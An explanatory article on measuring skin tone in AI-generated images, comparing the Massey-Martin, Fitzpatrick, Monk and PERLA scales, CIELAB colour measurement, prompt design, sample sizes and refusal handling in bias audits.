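# Measuring skin tone in AI-generated images: the Massey-Martin scale, other skin-tone scales and colour measurement

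## What a skin-tone audit measures

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Examples include Google's Gemini image models, OpenAI's GPT Image and Stable Diffusion, a family of models that anyone can download. A realistic portrait has to show a face, an age and a skin colour, even if the prompt is only "a person". In a skin-tone audit, researchers test which skin colours a model produces, without examining its internal workings. They generate many pictures under stated conditions, measure how light or dark the skin looks in each one, and report the pattern.

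The public has complained that image generators show both too much and too little dark skin. In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025) note that Google suspended image generation in its Gemini chatbot after it produced pictures of German soldiers of 1943 with dark skin. They also cite an investigation of three other generators, which found that only 9 percent of the pictures of "a beautiful woman" showed dark skin.

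A researcher can learn very little from one picture, because the same prompt gives a different picture on each run. Suppose a model shows darker skin in a fifth of its pictures of "a person". Someone who generates ten pictures will see no darker skin about one time in nine, and may wrongly conclude that the model never produces it. Researchers can instead generate many pictures and estimate a share, or an average with a spread around it. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, ran each of four neutral prompts 400 times on each of two commercial models, for a total of 3,200 pictures. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, ran 150 prompts 100 times each on three models.

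The share of images that show a given group depends on the prompt as much as on the model, so an audit's figure describes the model with a particular list of prompts. In Balestrio's sample, GPT Image 1.5 produced women in 0.8 percent of its pictures of "a human being" and in 72.5 percent of its pictures of "someone", two phrases most people would treat as interchangeable.

### Skin tone and race

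Skin tone is how light or dark skin looks. Race is a social category whose boundaries differ between countries. Tone and race are loosely correlated, which is the main reason researchers measure tone.

Racial and ethnic categories correspond only loosely to skin tone. In the New Immigrant Survey, a large US study of people who became lawful permanent residents in 2003, interviewers rated respondents' skin on the Massey-Martin scale, which runs from 0 for albinism to 10 for the darkest skin. The economist Joni Hersch (2008) analysed the ratings in *Profiling the New Immigrant Worker* and found that white respondents were lightest on average and Black respondents darkest, but with a good deal of overlap. Among immigrants from mostly Hispanic countries, the darkest tenth and the lightest tenth were at least five points apart. For mostly Asian countries the gap was four points. Men born in China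 averaged 3.3 and men born in India 5.0, though a form with a single box for "Asian" would put them together.

Generated pictures show the same problem, and their racial labels are guesses. Mucher and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, sort each picture by apparent race, then measured the skin on a lightness scale from 0 for black to 100 for white. Among pictures labelled Black, the average lightness was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 48.0 for Flux Schnell and 50.1 for Imagen 4 Fast, though the Imagen average is based on only 172 pictures. An audit that only counted racial labels would miss these differences.

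The race labels are also uncertain. Two members of the research team sorted a random sample of 300 pictures by race and agreed with a kappa of 0.786, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini's agreement with them averaged 0.715. For the Hispanic category the figure fell to 0.463, and most disagreements were between Hispanic and white.

Measuring skin tone does not replace measuring race. Of the three models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo differed most from US census figures by race, but it also produced the darkest and most varied skin. The models would therefore rank differently on racial representation than on skin tone, and both rankings would be valid.

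### Colourism

Colourism is unequal treatment by skin tone, including treatment within one racial group. It gives researchers a second reason to measure tone, because a person's shade may have consequences that a racial label doesn't capture.

The best-known figure comes from Hersch's 2008 study of new legal immigrants to the United States, which found that those with the lightest skin earned on average 17 percent more per hour than comparable immigrants with the darkest. The comparison controlled for education, English, occupation before migrating, family background, height, race, ethnicity and country of birth. The 17 percent is based on an estimate that wages were 1.7 percent lower for each step darker on the scale, over the ten steps from end to end. Few people are at the ends, and the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles within a group is about 7 to 9 percent.

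The slope hardly moved when Hersch left Black immigrants out of the sample (1.6 percent), so the result isn't just the gap between Black and white wages. It shrank to 1.2 percent when she added people whose birthplace the data gave only by region, and to 1.1 percent when she controlled for the immigrant's current US job and visa, though discrimination may itself affect who gets which job. Hersch calls discrimination a residual hypothesis, meaning that it is the explanation left after she rules out others.

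No later survey has recorded immigrants' skin colour, so Hersch (2024), in *Colorism and immigrant earnings in the United States, 2015–2024*, estimated it for 206,961 immigrants in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly labour survey. She gave each one the average skin rating that interviewers in 2003 had recorded for people of the same sex and country of birth, or region where the country was missing. Wages were 3.4 percent lower for each step darker on the scale, after controlling for age, education and sex. Adding controls for immigration history, location and current job reduced the gap to 1.7 percent. In a separate comparison that added race and ethnicity but left out current job, the gap was 0.6 percent.

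The update is weaker evidence than the original, despite a sample about a hundred times larger. It gives everyone of the same sex born in the same country the same skin-colour value, so Hersch could not also control for country of birth. If employers undervalue diplomas from certain countries, and people from those countries happen to have darker skin on average, the difference will look like a penalty for skin colour. She argues that errors in the ratings are random and would only make the penalty look smaller. That is fair for rating errors, but it doesn't address differences between countries. The update does support the claim that the pattern has persisted since 2003, where the comparable slope was 3.1 percent.

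These findings about people and pay make it reasonable to care whether pictures associate dark skin with poverty or crime, but they are not evidence that pictures cause wage gaps.

### Describing skin colour with three numbers

The lightness figure in the audit by Mucher and colleagues is L*, one of three coordinates in CIELAB, a colour space that an international standards body introduced in 1976. L* runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. The a* coordinate runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b* from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). Skin is a mixture of red and yellow, so its a* and b* values are normally positive.

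Many researchers draw the line between light and dark skin at an L* of 60. Wilson and colleagues found an average L* of 66.8 in the pictures Stable Diffusion 1.5 made when prompted for a photo of a person with no further description. The newer Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of a Black or African American person averaged 32.7.

An image file's red, green and blue values are poorly suited to comparing skin tones because equal steps in them do not look equally large to people. CIELAB's designers built it to make equal steps look roughly equal. The distance between two colours in CIELAB, written ΔE, therefore helps indicate whether a viewer would notice the difference. For facial skin, Wilson and colleagues take a ΔE below 5 to mean that two tones look very similar or the same.

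The balance of a* and b* gives the undertone, which is how red or yellow the skin looks, whatever its lightness. Researchers usually express it as a hue angle between 0 degrees for red and 90 for yellow. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) showed that measuring only lightness can hide an imbalance in undertone. In FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs of real faces, about 34 percent were classed as dark, but fewer than 5 percent were both dark and on the yellow side of a 55-degree cutoff. Two image generators trained on FFHQ produced almost the same proportions. Most audits still report only lightness, so they do not measure undertone.

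### There is no true tone to check against

A researcher who doubts a skin-tone measurement from a photograph of a real person can go back and measure the person's skin. For *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024), researchers measured volunteers' hands and cheekbones with a calibrated hand-held sensor that images a 7-square-millimetre patch of skin. Such readings give what Thong and colleagues call the true skin colour, which is the colour of the skin itself, apart from lighting or the camera. The apparent colour is the colour in the picture.

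A generated person has no skin outside the picture, so there is nobody to measure with a sensor. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) made a parallel point about identity, writing that the "fictive humans" in these images have no inherent gender or ethnicity, only features that viewers read as social markers. Mucher and colleagues likewise say that race has no possible ground truth, especially in artificial images.

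Some studies of generated images nonetheless refer to true or underlying skin tone. Lu (2025), in *TrueSkin*, built a dataset of 7,299 images, each labelled with one of six classes of true skin tone. One portrait shows a woman under strong red light. Most of her skin looks red, but a small dim patch in the middle of her face suggests that she is pale, so she is labelled pale. Six annotators judged each image this way, and Lu kept those on which at least four agreed. This is a sensible way to infer a person's skin tone from a photograph. But 5,509 of the images came from a generator, and for those the label records only that most annotators, after allowing for the light, named the same tone.

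Balestrio uses software to adjust each picture's colours before measuring, aiming to separate lighting from underlying pigmentation. A generated picture has no pigmentation to recover, so the correction can at best estimate how the skin would look if the light in the scene were neutral. This is a convention, but a useful one if the researcher corrects every picture in the same way.

When two methods give different tones for the same generated face, no outside fact can show which is right. Researchers can check whether raters agree with one another and whether a method gives consistent results, and they can publish the conditions of measurement. The lack of an outside reference matters less than it might seem, because viewers see only the apparent tone, and any stereotype the picture reinforces works through that tone.

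### Two questions

A skin-tone audit can measure how often darker skin appears in images from a neutral prompt, which names no sex, race, age or skin tone. The natural comparison is with a reference population, meaning the real distribution of skin tones in a country or the world. An audit can also measure which prompts produce darker skin, for example by testing whether pictures of a poor person show darker skin than pictures of a person.

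A model's default pictures of people can become darker while the gap between prompts widens. Wilson and colleagues generated 50 pictures for each of 93 stigmatised identities with three versions of Stable Diffusion. Critics had complained that these models defaulted to light skin, and pictures of a plain "person" did darken, from an average L* of 66.8 in version 1.5 to 58.3 in Stable Diffusion XL. Over the same releases, pictures for "working class or poor" darkened much more, from 61.2 to 38.1, so the gap between the two prompts grew from under 6 points to about 20.

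The lack of a true skin tone is a bigger problem for measuring how often darker skin appears than for comparing prompts. Measuring frequency requires a cut-off, and small shifts in the light can push faces across it. Stable Diffusion XL's average "person", at 58.3, counts as dark under the usual cut-off of 60, but would count as light if the scene were two points brighter. Comparing prompts needs no cut-off, and lighting that affects all the pictures equally doesn't change the difference between them. The comparison can mislead, though, if a prompt also changes the lighting, for example by putting poor people in gloomy streets. Wilson and colleagues added "neutral background, daylight" to every prompt to limit this.

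To audit skin tone, researchers choose a scale or a colour measure, write the prompts, and decide how many images to generate for each and what population to compare them with. People then rate the skin by eye, or software computes its colour from the pixels. After accounting for lighting, colour casts and make-up, the researchers count how often darker skin appears and compare the results across prompts.

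## The skin-tone scales and which to choose

Researchers who rate generated images by eye commonly use one of four scales: Massey-Martin, Fitzpatrick, Monk or PERLA. Sociologists made three of them to study inequality among real people, and a dermatologist made the Fitzpatrick scale to set doses of ultraviolet light. None of the four was designed for generated images, and their origins affect what a score means when the rater sees only a picture.

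### Massey-Martin

The sociologist Douglas Massey and the project manager Jennifer Martin made their scale in 2003 for the New Immigrant Survey. Their chart shows ten drawn hands of the same shape, each with a white shirt cuff, numbered from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). The scale also has a 0 for albinism, which has no drawing. Survey researchers count the 0 and call this an 11-point scale, while audits score from 1 to 10.

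The interviewers had to memorise the chart and could not look at it during the interview, according to Cohen, DiMarco and colleagues (2023) in *Colorimetric Scale for Skin of Color*. Respondents never saw it. When the data came out, Hainmueller (2006), in *New Immigrant Survey (NIS 2003) Online*, called the measure "controversial and much discussed".

According to Hersch, the survey's managers noticed that interviewers were choosing 0, which has no drawing, too often. They sent out a memo saying that 0 meant albinism, but 43 percent of the interviews were already complete. An audit avoids this problem by starting at 1, though its raters still need to know that ordinary pale skin scores 1.

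The interviewers' manual also explained that lighter-skinned people tend to fare better and that the ratings would help to detect discrimination. Hersch concedes that this may have led interviewers to see better-off people as lighter, though she thinks the effect was small because the ratings agree closely with instrument readings of skin. Raters in an audit could make the same mistake if they see that the prompt was "a poor person".

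Later surveys dropped the hand and the sleeve. In *Measuring Skin Color*, Gordon, Branigan and colleagues explain that critics saw both as signals of gender and social class. Gordon and colleagues left both out of their own version, as the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997 had done. In *Best Practices for Measuring Skin Color in Surveys*, Gordon, Branigan and colleagues (2024) showed raters a plain circle cut from each of the ten hands. Audits have an even stronger reason to leave out the hand and sleeve, because a white cuff could influence raters when a researcher is testing whether a model gives lighter skin to office workers.

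The main advantage of the Massey-Martin scale is the amount of US data collected with it. The New Immigrant Survey and the 1997 youth survey used it, as did the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, the American National Election Studies and the General Social Survey, a long-running study of US adults. The General Social Survey stopped using it in 2024, partly because interviewers had put between a third and a half of all respondents in the lightest category. The scale's ten colours also vary little in undertone, so it records almost nothing but darkness.

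### Fitzpatrick types used as a colour chart

Thomas Fitzpatrick, a dermatologist at Harvard, devised his classification in 1975 for patients with psoriasis. Their treatment combined a drug that makes skin sensitive to light with ultraviolet A, and doctors needed to choose a safe first dose of ultraviolet A for each patient. Doctors had given some people too much when they went by hair and eye colour, so Fitzpatrick asked patients how their skin reacted to the sun instead. Cohen and colleagues report that the two US trials involved had 1,678 patients.

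Type I skin always burns and never tans. Type II usually burns and tans with difficulty, type III sometimes burns mildly and tans an average amount, and type IV rarely burns and tans easily. All four types described white people. A 1976 revision added type V for brown skin and type VI for black skin. According to *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity*, the classification bases types I to IV on the skin's response to ultraviolet light, but types V and VI on pigmentation or ethnic origin.

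Computer-vision researchers later adopted the six types as labels for how dark a face looks. Mucher and colleagues list several studies of bias that did so, including the 2023 audit of Stable Diffusion by Nicoletti and Bass. A generated person has no history of sunburn to report, so a "type V" label in an audit means that a rater or a program matched the face's colour to a chart.

The Fitzpatrick scale has no official colour chart. Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025), in *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, note that Fitzpatrick's original had no visual component, so they used a chart they found online for their study of 90 hospital patients. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, in *How Well Do Contemporary and Historical Skin Color Rating Scales*, left Fitzpatrick out of their comparison because the swatches in circulation differ widely in colour. Two audits can both report a share of type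 IV faces but use different colours for that type. Anyone who uses the types for images should publish the swatches they used.

The evidence suggests that each Fitzpatrick type covers too wide a range of colour for a chart to work. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 patients in roughly equal numbers across the six types, which a dermatologist assigned from a sun-reaction questionnaire. They measured the skin colour of 47 of them with a colorimeter. On an index of how tightly each category groups together, where lower is better, Monk scored 2.70, a 138-shade guide from the colour company Pantone scored 7.59 and Fitzpatrick scored 10.59. Fitzpatrick types IV to VI were the loosest groups. Of the ten patients with type IV skin, four were white, two were Black, one was Asian and one was American Indian.

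Some of that gap probably comes from the study's design. Each patient had one Fitzpatrick type for all the body parts measured, while raters gave each part its own Monk score. On another index, none of the three scales sorted skin into clear groups, which is unsurprising because skin tone varies continuously. In a test more directly relevant to images, the same study had users of a mobile app guess the patients' Fitzpatrick types from magnified photographs of their skin. They were right 55.8 percent of the time overall, but only 36.1 percent of the time for type IV.

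In *Beyond Fitzpatrick* (2025), a program that classified skin tone in clinical and AI-generated pictures was 89 to 92 percent accurate against the Monk scale, but 0 to 20 percent accurate against Fitzpatrick types.

The other complaint about the Fitzpatrick scale is that it covers darker skin poorly. Four of its six types describe white skin, which leaves two for most of the world's population. For *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?*, Monk and Eyee (2024) surveyed 2,214 people in the United States, who judged the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than either the Monk scale or a 40-shade cosmetics palette. The difference was larger among people with darker skin.

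A UK survey of medical students also supports this. *A National Exploration of Medical Students' Views Surrounding Skin Color Terminology* (McSwiney, Hutchison and colleagues, 2026) reports 367 responses from 22 medical schools. Of these students, 56 percent placed themselves between or outside the six skin tones pictured, and comments asked for more of the darker tones. Respondents were self-selected, and nearly half were white. Any chart with only six colours will leave many people between two pictures, so the 56 percent is better evidence that the scale is coarse than that it neglects dark skin. The students' comments are more relevant evidence of that neglect.

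Goon, Banfield and colleagues (2021) argue in *Skin cancers in skin types IV–VI* that the scale has been of limited use because self-perception differs around the world, particularly among people with skin of colour. Cu and colleagues found that patients tended to place themselves nearer the ends of the chart than outside raters did. This also happened on the Monk scale, so a better set of colours will not remove the difference.

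Researchers keep using Fitzpatrick types mainly so they can compare their results with older ones. *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature*, a study of published medical images, gives this as one of its reasons. Its classifier chose the same type as a dermatologist for 45.7 percent of the images and came within one type for 90.7 percent. The researchers merged the six types into three pairs before drawing conclusions, a sensible precaution for anyone who has to repeat an older audit.

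### Monk

Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist, began work on his scale in 2019, when he and his wife were expecting a child and wondered what skin tone it would have. She urged him to develop a comprehensive scale (Harvard Gazette, *Teaching algorithms about skin tones*, 2022). The scale has ten swatches from light to dark. In May 2022 Google adopted it for products such as image search and released it for anyone to use. Monk has since reported that Meta and national surveys on inequality, health and ageing also use it.

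Monk settled on ten shades because raters struggle to use more. Google's *A closer look at the research* describes reliable rating with 40 shades as almost impossible. Weir and colleagues also found less agreement on a scale with more shades. Two raters who scored patients' skin in person agreed with a kappa of 0.75 on the Monk scale, but with the 138-shade Pantone guide their agreement fell to 0.45 for depth of colour and 0.37 for undertone.

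Ten shades also seem to be enough for people to feel represented. In Monk and Eyee's survey, respondents rated the Monk scale and the 40-shade cosmetics palette about equally. Monk designed the Monk scale and Eyee worked at the company that adopted it, so an independent repeat would be useful. The survey measured whether people felt that a scale included them, not whether its colours match real skin.

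The Monk scale's weak point is its colours. Monk drew on fieldwork in the United States and Brazil to choose them, but Weir and colleagues could find no public account of how he selected or spaced the shades. According to *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026), he defined the reference colours under uncalibrated lighting. These flaws are tolerable when a rater picks the nearest swatch by eye, but they matter more for software, because the swatches are unevenly spaced in colour space and a program will follow that spacing exactly.

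### PERLA

The Project on Ethnicity and Race in Latin America (PERLA) formed in 2008 to run nationally representative surveys in a region where censuses asked only one or two questions about race. Its palette has eleven colours, numbered from 1 (lightest) to 11 (darkest). According to PERLA's *The Color Palette*, the team took the colours from photographs on the internet and tested them extensively for ease of use and for coverage of the skin tones interviewers met in the field. Interviewers rated the respondent's face without showing the respondent the palette. This method suits an audit of portraits, where the face is often the only skin in view.

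PERLA's designers also wanted to include redness and yellowness, which the Massey-Martin colours mostly lack. They only partly succeeded, because the eleven colours still form a single sequence. A rater may have to give the same score to two equally dark faces even if one is redder and the other yellower. When Gordon and colleagues measured skin with an instrument, redness and yellowness were both highest among people in the middle of the scale and lower towards the ends, so a researcher cannot tell from a PERLA score how red or yellow the skin is.

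A chart from the cosmetics company L'Oréal separates darkness from undertone, with 66 colours in eleven levels of darkness and six of undertone. But in Gordon and colleagues' 2024 study, raters' choices on this chart followed instrument readings much more closely for darkness than for undertone. An audit that needs undertone should compute it from the pixels.

PERLA has the best population data outside the United States. Interviewers for the AmericasBarometer, a regular survey across the Americas, have used it since 2012. *Unveiling the Cosmic Race* (2022) used those ratings for 25 Latin American countries. In 15 of them, most people call themselves mestizo, meaning of mixed descent, a label that covers a wide range of skin tones.

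The palette now also has US data, because the General Social Survey replaced Massey-Martin with PERLA for 2024. While preparing the change, the survey's staff found two versions of the palette online, as Wells (2026) reports in *Implementing the PERLA Skin Tone Scale in the GSS*. The two shared ten of their eleven colours, but the version on a Princeton website began with a much lighter tone, so colours 1 to 3 of the official version appeared there as 2 to 4. The same pale face could therefore score 1 on one chart and 2 on the other.

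The staff confirmed the official version with Edward Telles, the sociologist behind PERLA, then added an extra light colour to distinguish more of the lightest-skinned respondents. This gave the scale twelve points. Researchers have to merge points 1 and 2 to compare its results with other PERLA data. Audits should publish the colour code of every swatch they used, because "PERLA" can refer to more than one chart.

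### When an average score makes sense

Audits often report a mean score, such as 3.4 on a ten-point scale. A mean treats the scale as cardinal, meaning that each step is the same size. If the scale is only ordinal, the points are in order but the steps may differ in size, so a mean may mislead. Researchers can instead report medians or the share of images at each point.

Hersch makes the main case for averaging Massey-Martin scores. She compared the scores with skin reflectance, the share of light that skin reflects, for nine countries that appeared in both the New Immigrant Survey and a published reflectance table. The two measures correlated at 0.82 when she compared only the order of the countries, and at 0.95 when she treated the scores as evenly spaced numbers. She also tested whether each step on the scale went with the same change in wages, and could not reject that it did. In her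 2024 paper she repeats that averages are appropriate for this scale, but not for surveys with only three to five categories such as "light" and "medium".

This is a reasonable defence of her own use of the scale. But nine countries that range from Russia to Nigeria differ so much in average skin tone that a few uneven steps would hardly affect the correlation. The wage test shows that pay falls evenly with the score, which is only weak evidence that the colours are evenly spaced.

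Khan and colleagues looked at the colours directly by reading the lightness (L*) of every swatch from digital copies of the charts.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massey-Martin L* | 86 | 70 | 62 | 54 | 47 | 42 | 33 | 30 | 30 | 21 | – |
| PERLA L* | 88 | 80 | 81 | 74 | 65 | 50 | 41 | 32 | 23 | 16 | 16 |

On the Massey-Martin scale, colours 1 and 2 differ by 16 points of lightness, while colours 8 and 9 have the same lightness. PERLA's third colour is slightly lighter than its second, and its last two are equally dark. Khan and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat both scales as ordinal, and that even the order is wrong in one or two places.

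Uneven steps in lightness between swatches can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose half of model A's images score 1 on the Massey-Martin scale and half score 4, while 60 percent of model B's score 2 and 40 percent score 3. Model A has the higher mean score, 2.5 against 2.4, so it appears to produce darker skin. But the swatches matched to its images have a mean lightness of 70, against 66.8 for model B, so its skin is lighter on average.

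Hersch's and Khan's positions may be easier to reconcile than they look. Interviewers in the New Immigrant Survey worked from memory, and may have treated the numbers as even steps from light to dark without recalling the hand pictured for each one. Khan and colleagues suggest that raters may also discount the colours when swatches are badly spaced. Raters in an audit normally have the swatches in front of them, so they are more likely to follow the uneven spacing. If so, Hersch's argument is weaker for images than for the survey interviews.

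A mean Massey-Martin or PERLA score is acceptable for showing large differences. Hersch's averages of 8.3 for men born in Nigeria and 2.0 for men born in Poland would be far apart however the scale's points were spaced. To support a difference of a few tenths between two models, researchers can report the share of images at each point, or replace each score with the lightness of its swatch before averaging. This conversion does not correct for how raters choose swatches. When Khan and colleagues tried it with the L'Oréal chart on 120 photographs, the average ratings correlated at 0.97 with lightness measured from the pixels, but raters chose swatches that were too dark for dark faces and too light for light ones.

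The same caution applies to the Monk scale because its swatches are uneven. A mean Fitzpatrick type has no clear meaning, because it averages a reaction to sunlight with a skin colour.

### Choosing a scale

The choice of scale should usually depend on the comparison population. An audit that compares generated images with people in Latin America should use PERLA, because the regional survey data are in PERLA scores. For the United States, researchers can use Massey-Martin with the older surveys or the twelve-point PERLA with the General Social Survey from 2024. The New Immigrant Survey covers only new legal immigrants, so its average does not describe the whole country.

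Some audits only compare prompts, for example "a person" with "a poor person", and don't need an outside population for comparison. The Monk scale is a good default for these audits because it has a suitable number of shades for labelling images and other computer-vision researchers use it. PERLA separates the lightest tones better than Massey-Martin does, which is useful if many of the images show pale skin. Fitzpatrick types are worth using only to repeat an earlier audit that used them, with the same chart.

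| Scale | Points | Direction | Population data | Fitness for photographs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massey-Martin | 10 drawn, plus an undrawn 0 | Higher is darker | Several US surveys, including the General Social Survey from 2012 until the 2024 change | Usable, with plain swatches in place of hands | Too few light tones |
| Fitzpatrick | 6 (I to VI) | Higher burns less; on colour charts, higher is darker | Medical studies that assign types by questionnaire | Poor, because a picture does not show how skin burns or tans | No standard colours, and only two types for brown and black skin |
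| Monk | 10 | Higher is darker | Some national surveys on inequality, health and ageing | Good for rating by eye | No public account of how the shades were chosen or spaced |
| PERLA | 11, or 12 in the General Social Survey | Higher is darker | AmericasBarometer from 2012; General Social Survey from 2024 | Good, since its designers made it for rating faces | Two versions in circulation, and uneven steps |

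## Prompts, sample size and the comparison population

After choosing a scale, researchers decide which prompts to use, how many images to generate and which real people to compare them with. Careful rating cannot correct mistakes in these choices. O'Malley, Veenhuizen and Ahmed (2024), in *Ensuring Appropriate Representation in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Medical Imagery*, audited images of the skin disease psoriasis and published their counts for every point of the scale, so anyone can recompute the results and see how much they depend on each choice.

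### Writing the prompts

A neutral prompt such as "a person" shows what a model draws when the person's appearance isn't specified. A role-naming prompt such as "a doctor" gives a job or circumstance but not appearance, so it can reveal stereotypes that "a person" does not. An explicit prompt names a race or skin tone and tests whether the images match it.

A model's default output and its response to explicit prompts can differ a lot. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,831 scenes in three versions each: one neutral, one matching a stereotype and one contradicting it. For example, a person, a Black runner or a white runner sprints on a track. They ran each version three times on Qwen-Image, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In scenes where all three neutral pictures showed the stereotype, the model followed 97 percent of requests that matched it and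 54 percent of requests that contradicted it. The scenes cover gender, religion and profession as well as race, so these are not skin-tone figures, but they show why an audit of neutral prompts can't predict how a model will respond to a request for a darker-skinned doctor.

How researchers choose their prompts limits what an average over them means. Dai and colleagues began with 4,705 scenes and kept those in which Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype. Qwen-Image showed the stereotype in 52 percent of the neutral pictures, but that rate applies only to scenes chosen for this tendency. Mucher and colleagues chose their 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames from the ones most common in each US racial group. This is a good way to test how a model treats a surname common among Black Americans, but an average over the 150 prompts applies only to those prompts, not to the US as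 a whole.

Prompt wording also matters, as Balestrio's gap between "a human being" and "someone" showed. The usual remedy is to write several versions of each prompt. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) used varied wordings for each of 160 topics and generated more than 50 pictures per topic. Researchers who pool the wordings should also publish the result for each one, because a pooled share of 30 percent may come from one wording at 60 percent and another at 0.

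Many auditors also fix the style of the picture. Mucher and colleagues added a long instruction to every prompt, asking for a photorealistic portrait of exactly one person facing the camera, with a clean background, like an ID photo. This makes the skin easier to measure and keeps the scenery from varying between prompts. But few users ask for ID photos, and a model might well draw different people for a passport picture than for a street scene, so auditors should not present a result from one style as a finding about the model in general.

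### Which model drew the picture, and from what prompt

The name "Stable Diffusion" is too vague to identify the model a researcher tested. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) counts about 56,240 text-to-image models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, many of them modified versions of other developers' models. The study found that recent general-purpose and photorealistic models were less biased than older ones, while models built to imitate an artistic style did worse. A useful audit gives the exact version and, for a commercial service, the dates when the researchers generated the images, since the company can change the model without changing its name.

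Many products also rewrite the user's prompt before the model receives it. DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model released in 2023, is the best-documented case. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) reports that the prompts rewritten for DALL-E 3 averaged nearly four sentences each. OpenAI's software had added words such as "diverse", "African", "Caucasian" and "Hispanic", and it often specified gender and age. A neutral prompt sent to such a product may therefore not be neutral when it reaches the model.

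Models that anyone can download may also rewrite prompts. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) reproduces the built-in instructions that Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5 use to expand short prompts into detailed ones. Before any image is generated, this step can introduce assumptions about who does which job.

An audit of a product with hidden prompt rewriting is still valid, because users also get images made from rewritten prompts. But it measures the rewriting software and the image model together, and the company can change either. When the service returns the rewritten prompt, researchers should save it with the image. They can then count how often the software added a racial or skin-tone word, and compare the images where it did with those where it didn't.

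### Refusals and pictures without visible skin

Some requests produce no picture, or a picture with no visible skin. O'Malley and colleagues did not score pictures with no visible skin, which removed four of DALL-E 3's 100 pictures and one of Midjourney's. *BiasIG* (2026) uses a program to label each person's sex, race and age, reruns it when the answer is "unknown", and discards the picture if the program keeps failing. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* left out pictures that were distorted, unclear, abstract or nonsensical.

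These rules are reasonable, but they can skew the result if the discarded pictures differ in skin tone from the rest. A face in deep shadow is more likely to count as unclear, and a rater may be more likely to see it as dark. To check how much this could matter, a researcher can assume that every discarded picture showed dark skin. For DALL-E 3, which had four missing pictures, this would raise the share at point 6 or above from 1 in 96 to 5 in 100, still far below the share in the US survey that O'Malley and colleagues used for comparison.

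The same check is much less reassuring when many pictures are missing. Dai and colleagues got no picture from Google's Nano Banana 2 for 21.2 percent of their neutral prompts, mostly those about race, religion and profession. If the missing pictures would have shown darker or lighter people than the rest, the true share could differ from the measured share by up to 21 percentage points. Audits should therefore publish the number of refusals and the number of pictures scored for each prompt.

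### How many pictures

All 99 of Midjourney's scored pictures in the psoriasis audit were at points 1 to 3 of the Massey-Martin scale, so none showed dark skin. But 99 pictures can't establish that the model never draws dark skin with psoriasis.

If the true share of dark pictures is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that all 99 pictures are light is (1 − *p*)⁹⁹. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is 2.98 percent, so the true share could be as high as about 3 percent without making 99 light pictures surprising. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a shortcut for estimating this limit when they have not yet seen a given complication. For more than 30 cases, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases. A stricter convention that allows only a 2.5 percent chance puts the limit for 99 pictures at 3.7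 percent.

| Pictures per prompt | Highest true share of dark pictures still compatible with seeing none | Margin of error on a measured share of 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | – |
| 16 | 17% | – |
| 30 | 10% | ±14 points |
| 50 | 6% | ±11 points |
| 100 | 3% | ±8 points |
| 400 | 0.7% | ±4 points |

Mucher and colleagues list nine earlier audits, which range from 6 pictures for each of 1,016 prompts to 10,000 for each of 40. *Analyzing Quality, Bias, and Performance in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) used 16 pictures for each of 176 prompts. With 6 or 16 pictures per prompt, a researcher can learn something about the whole list of prompts but very little about any one of them.

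Dai and colleagues tested how reliable three pictures are by generating three new ones for each of 300 of the scenes they had selected because the first three neutral pictures leaned towards a stereotype. Only 61 percent of these scenes leaned towards a stereotype again, compared with 9 percent of 300 scenes they had rejected. The selection clearly detected a real difference between scenes, but a researcher who called individual prompts biased on the strength of three pictures would often be wrong.

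Comparing two prompts takes more pictures than describing one. Suppose a model shows darker skin in 10 percent of its pictures of a lawyer and 20 percent of its pictures of a cleaner. A researcher needs about 200 pictures of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

Four hundred images of "a person" can give a precise estimate for that prompt, but another wording may give different results. Google's *Imagen 3* (2024) also counts the prompts whose images all fall into a single category of age, gender or skin tone. If half the prompts produced only dark skin and the other half only light skin, the overall share of 50 percent dark skin would look balanced, but this count would reveal the lack of variety within each prompt.

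### The psoriasis audit

O'Malley and colleagues, at the University of St Andrews medical school in Scotland, worried that teachers would illustrate skin disease with generated pictures that repeat a known fault of medical textbooks, which show too little dark skin. They submitted the paper in March 2024, so its results describe old models, but many people would choose the same design today.

O'Malley and colleagues gave DALL-E 3 and Midjourney the same prompt, "a photograph of an example of psoriasis", 100 times each. They included "an example of" because the software sometimes blocked the request without it. All three members of the team then scored each picture on the Massey-Martin scale, and they took the median, or middle score, so ratings of 2, 2 and 5 would give a score of 2. With three raters, the median is always a score that somebody gave, and one stray rating can't move it far.

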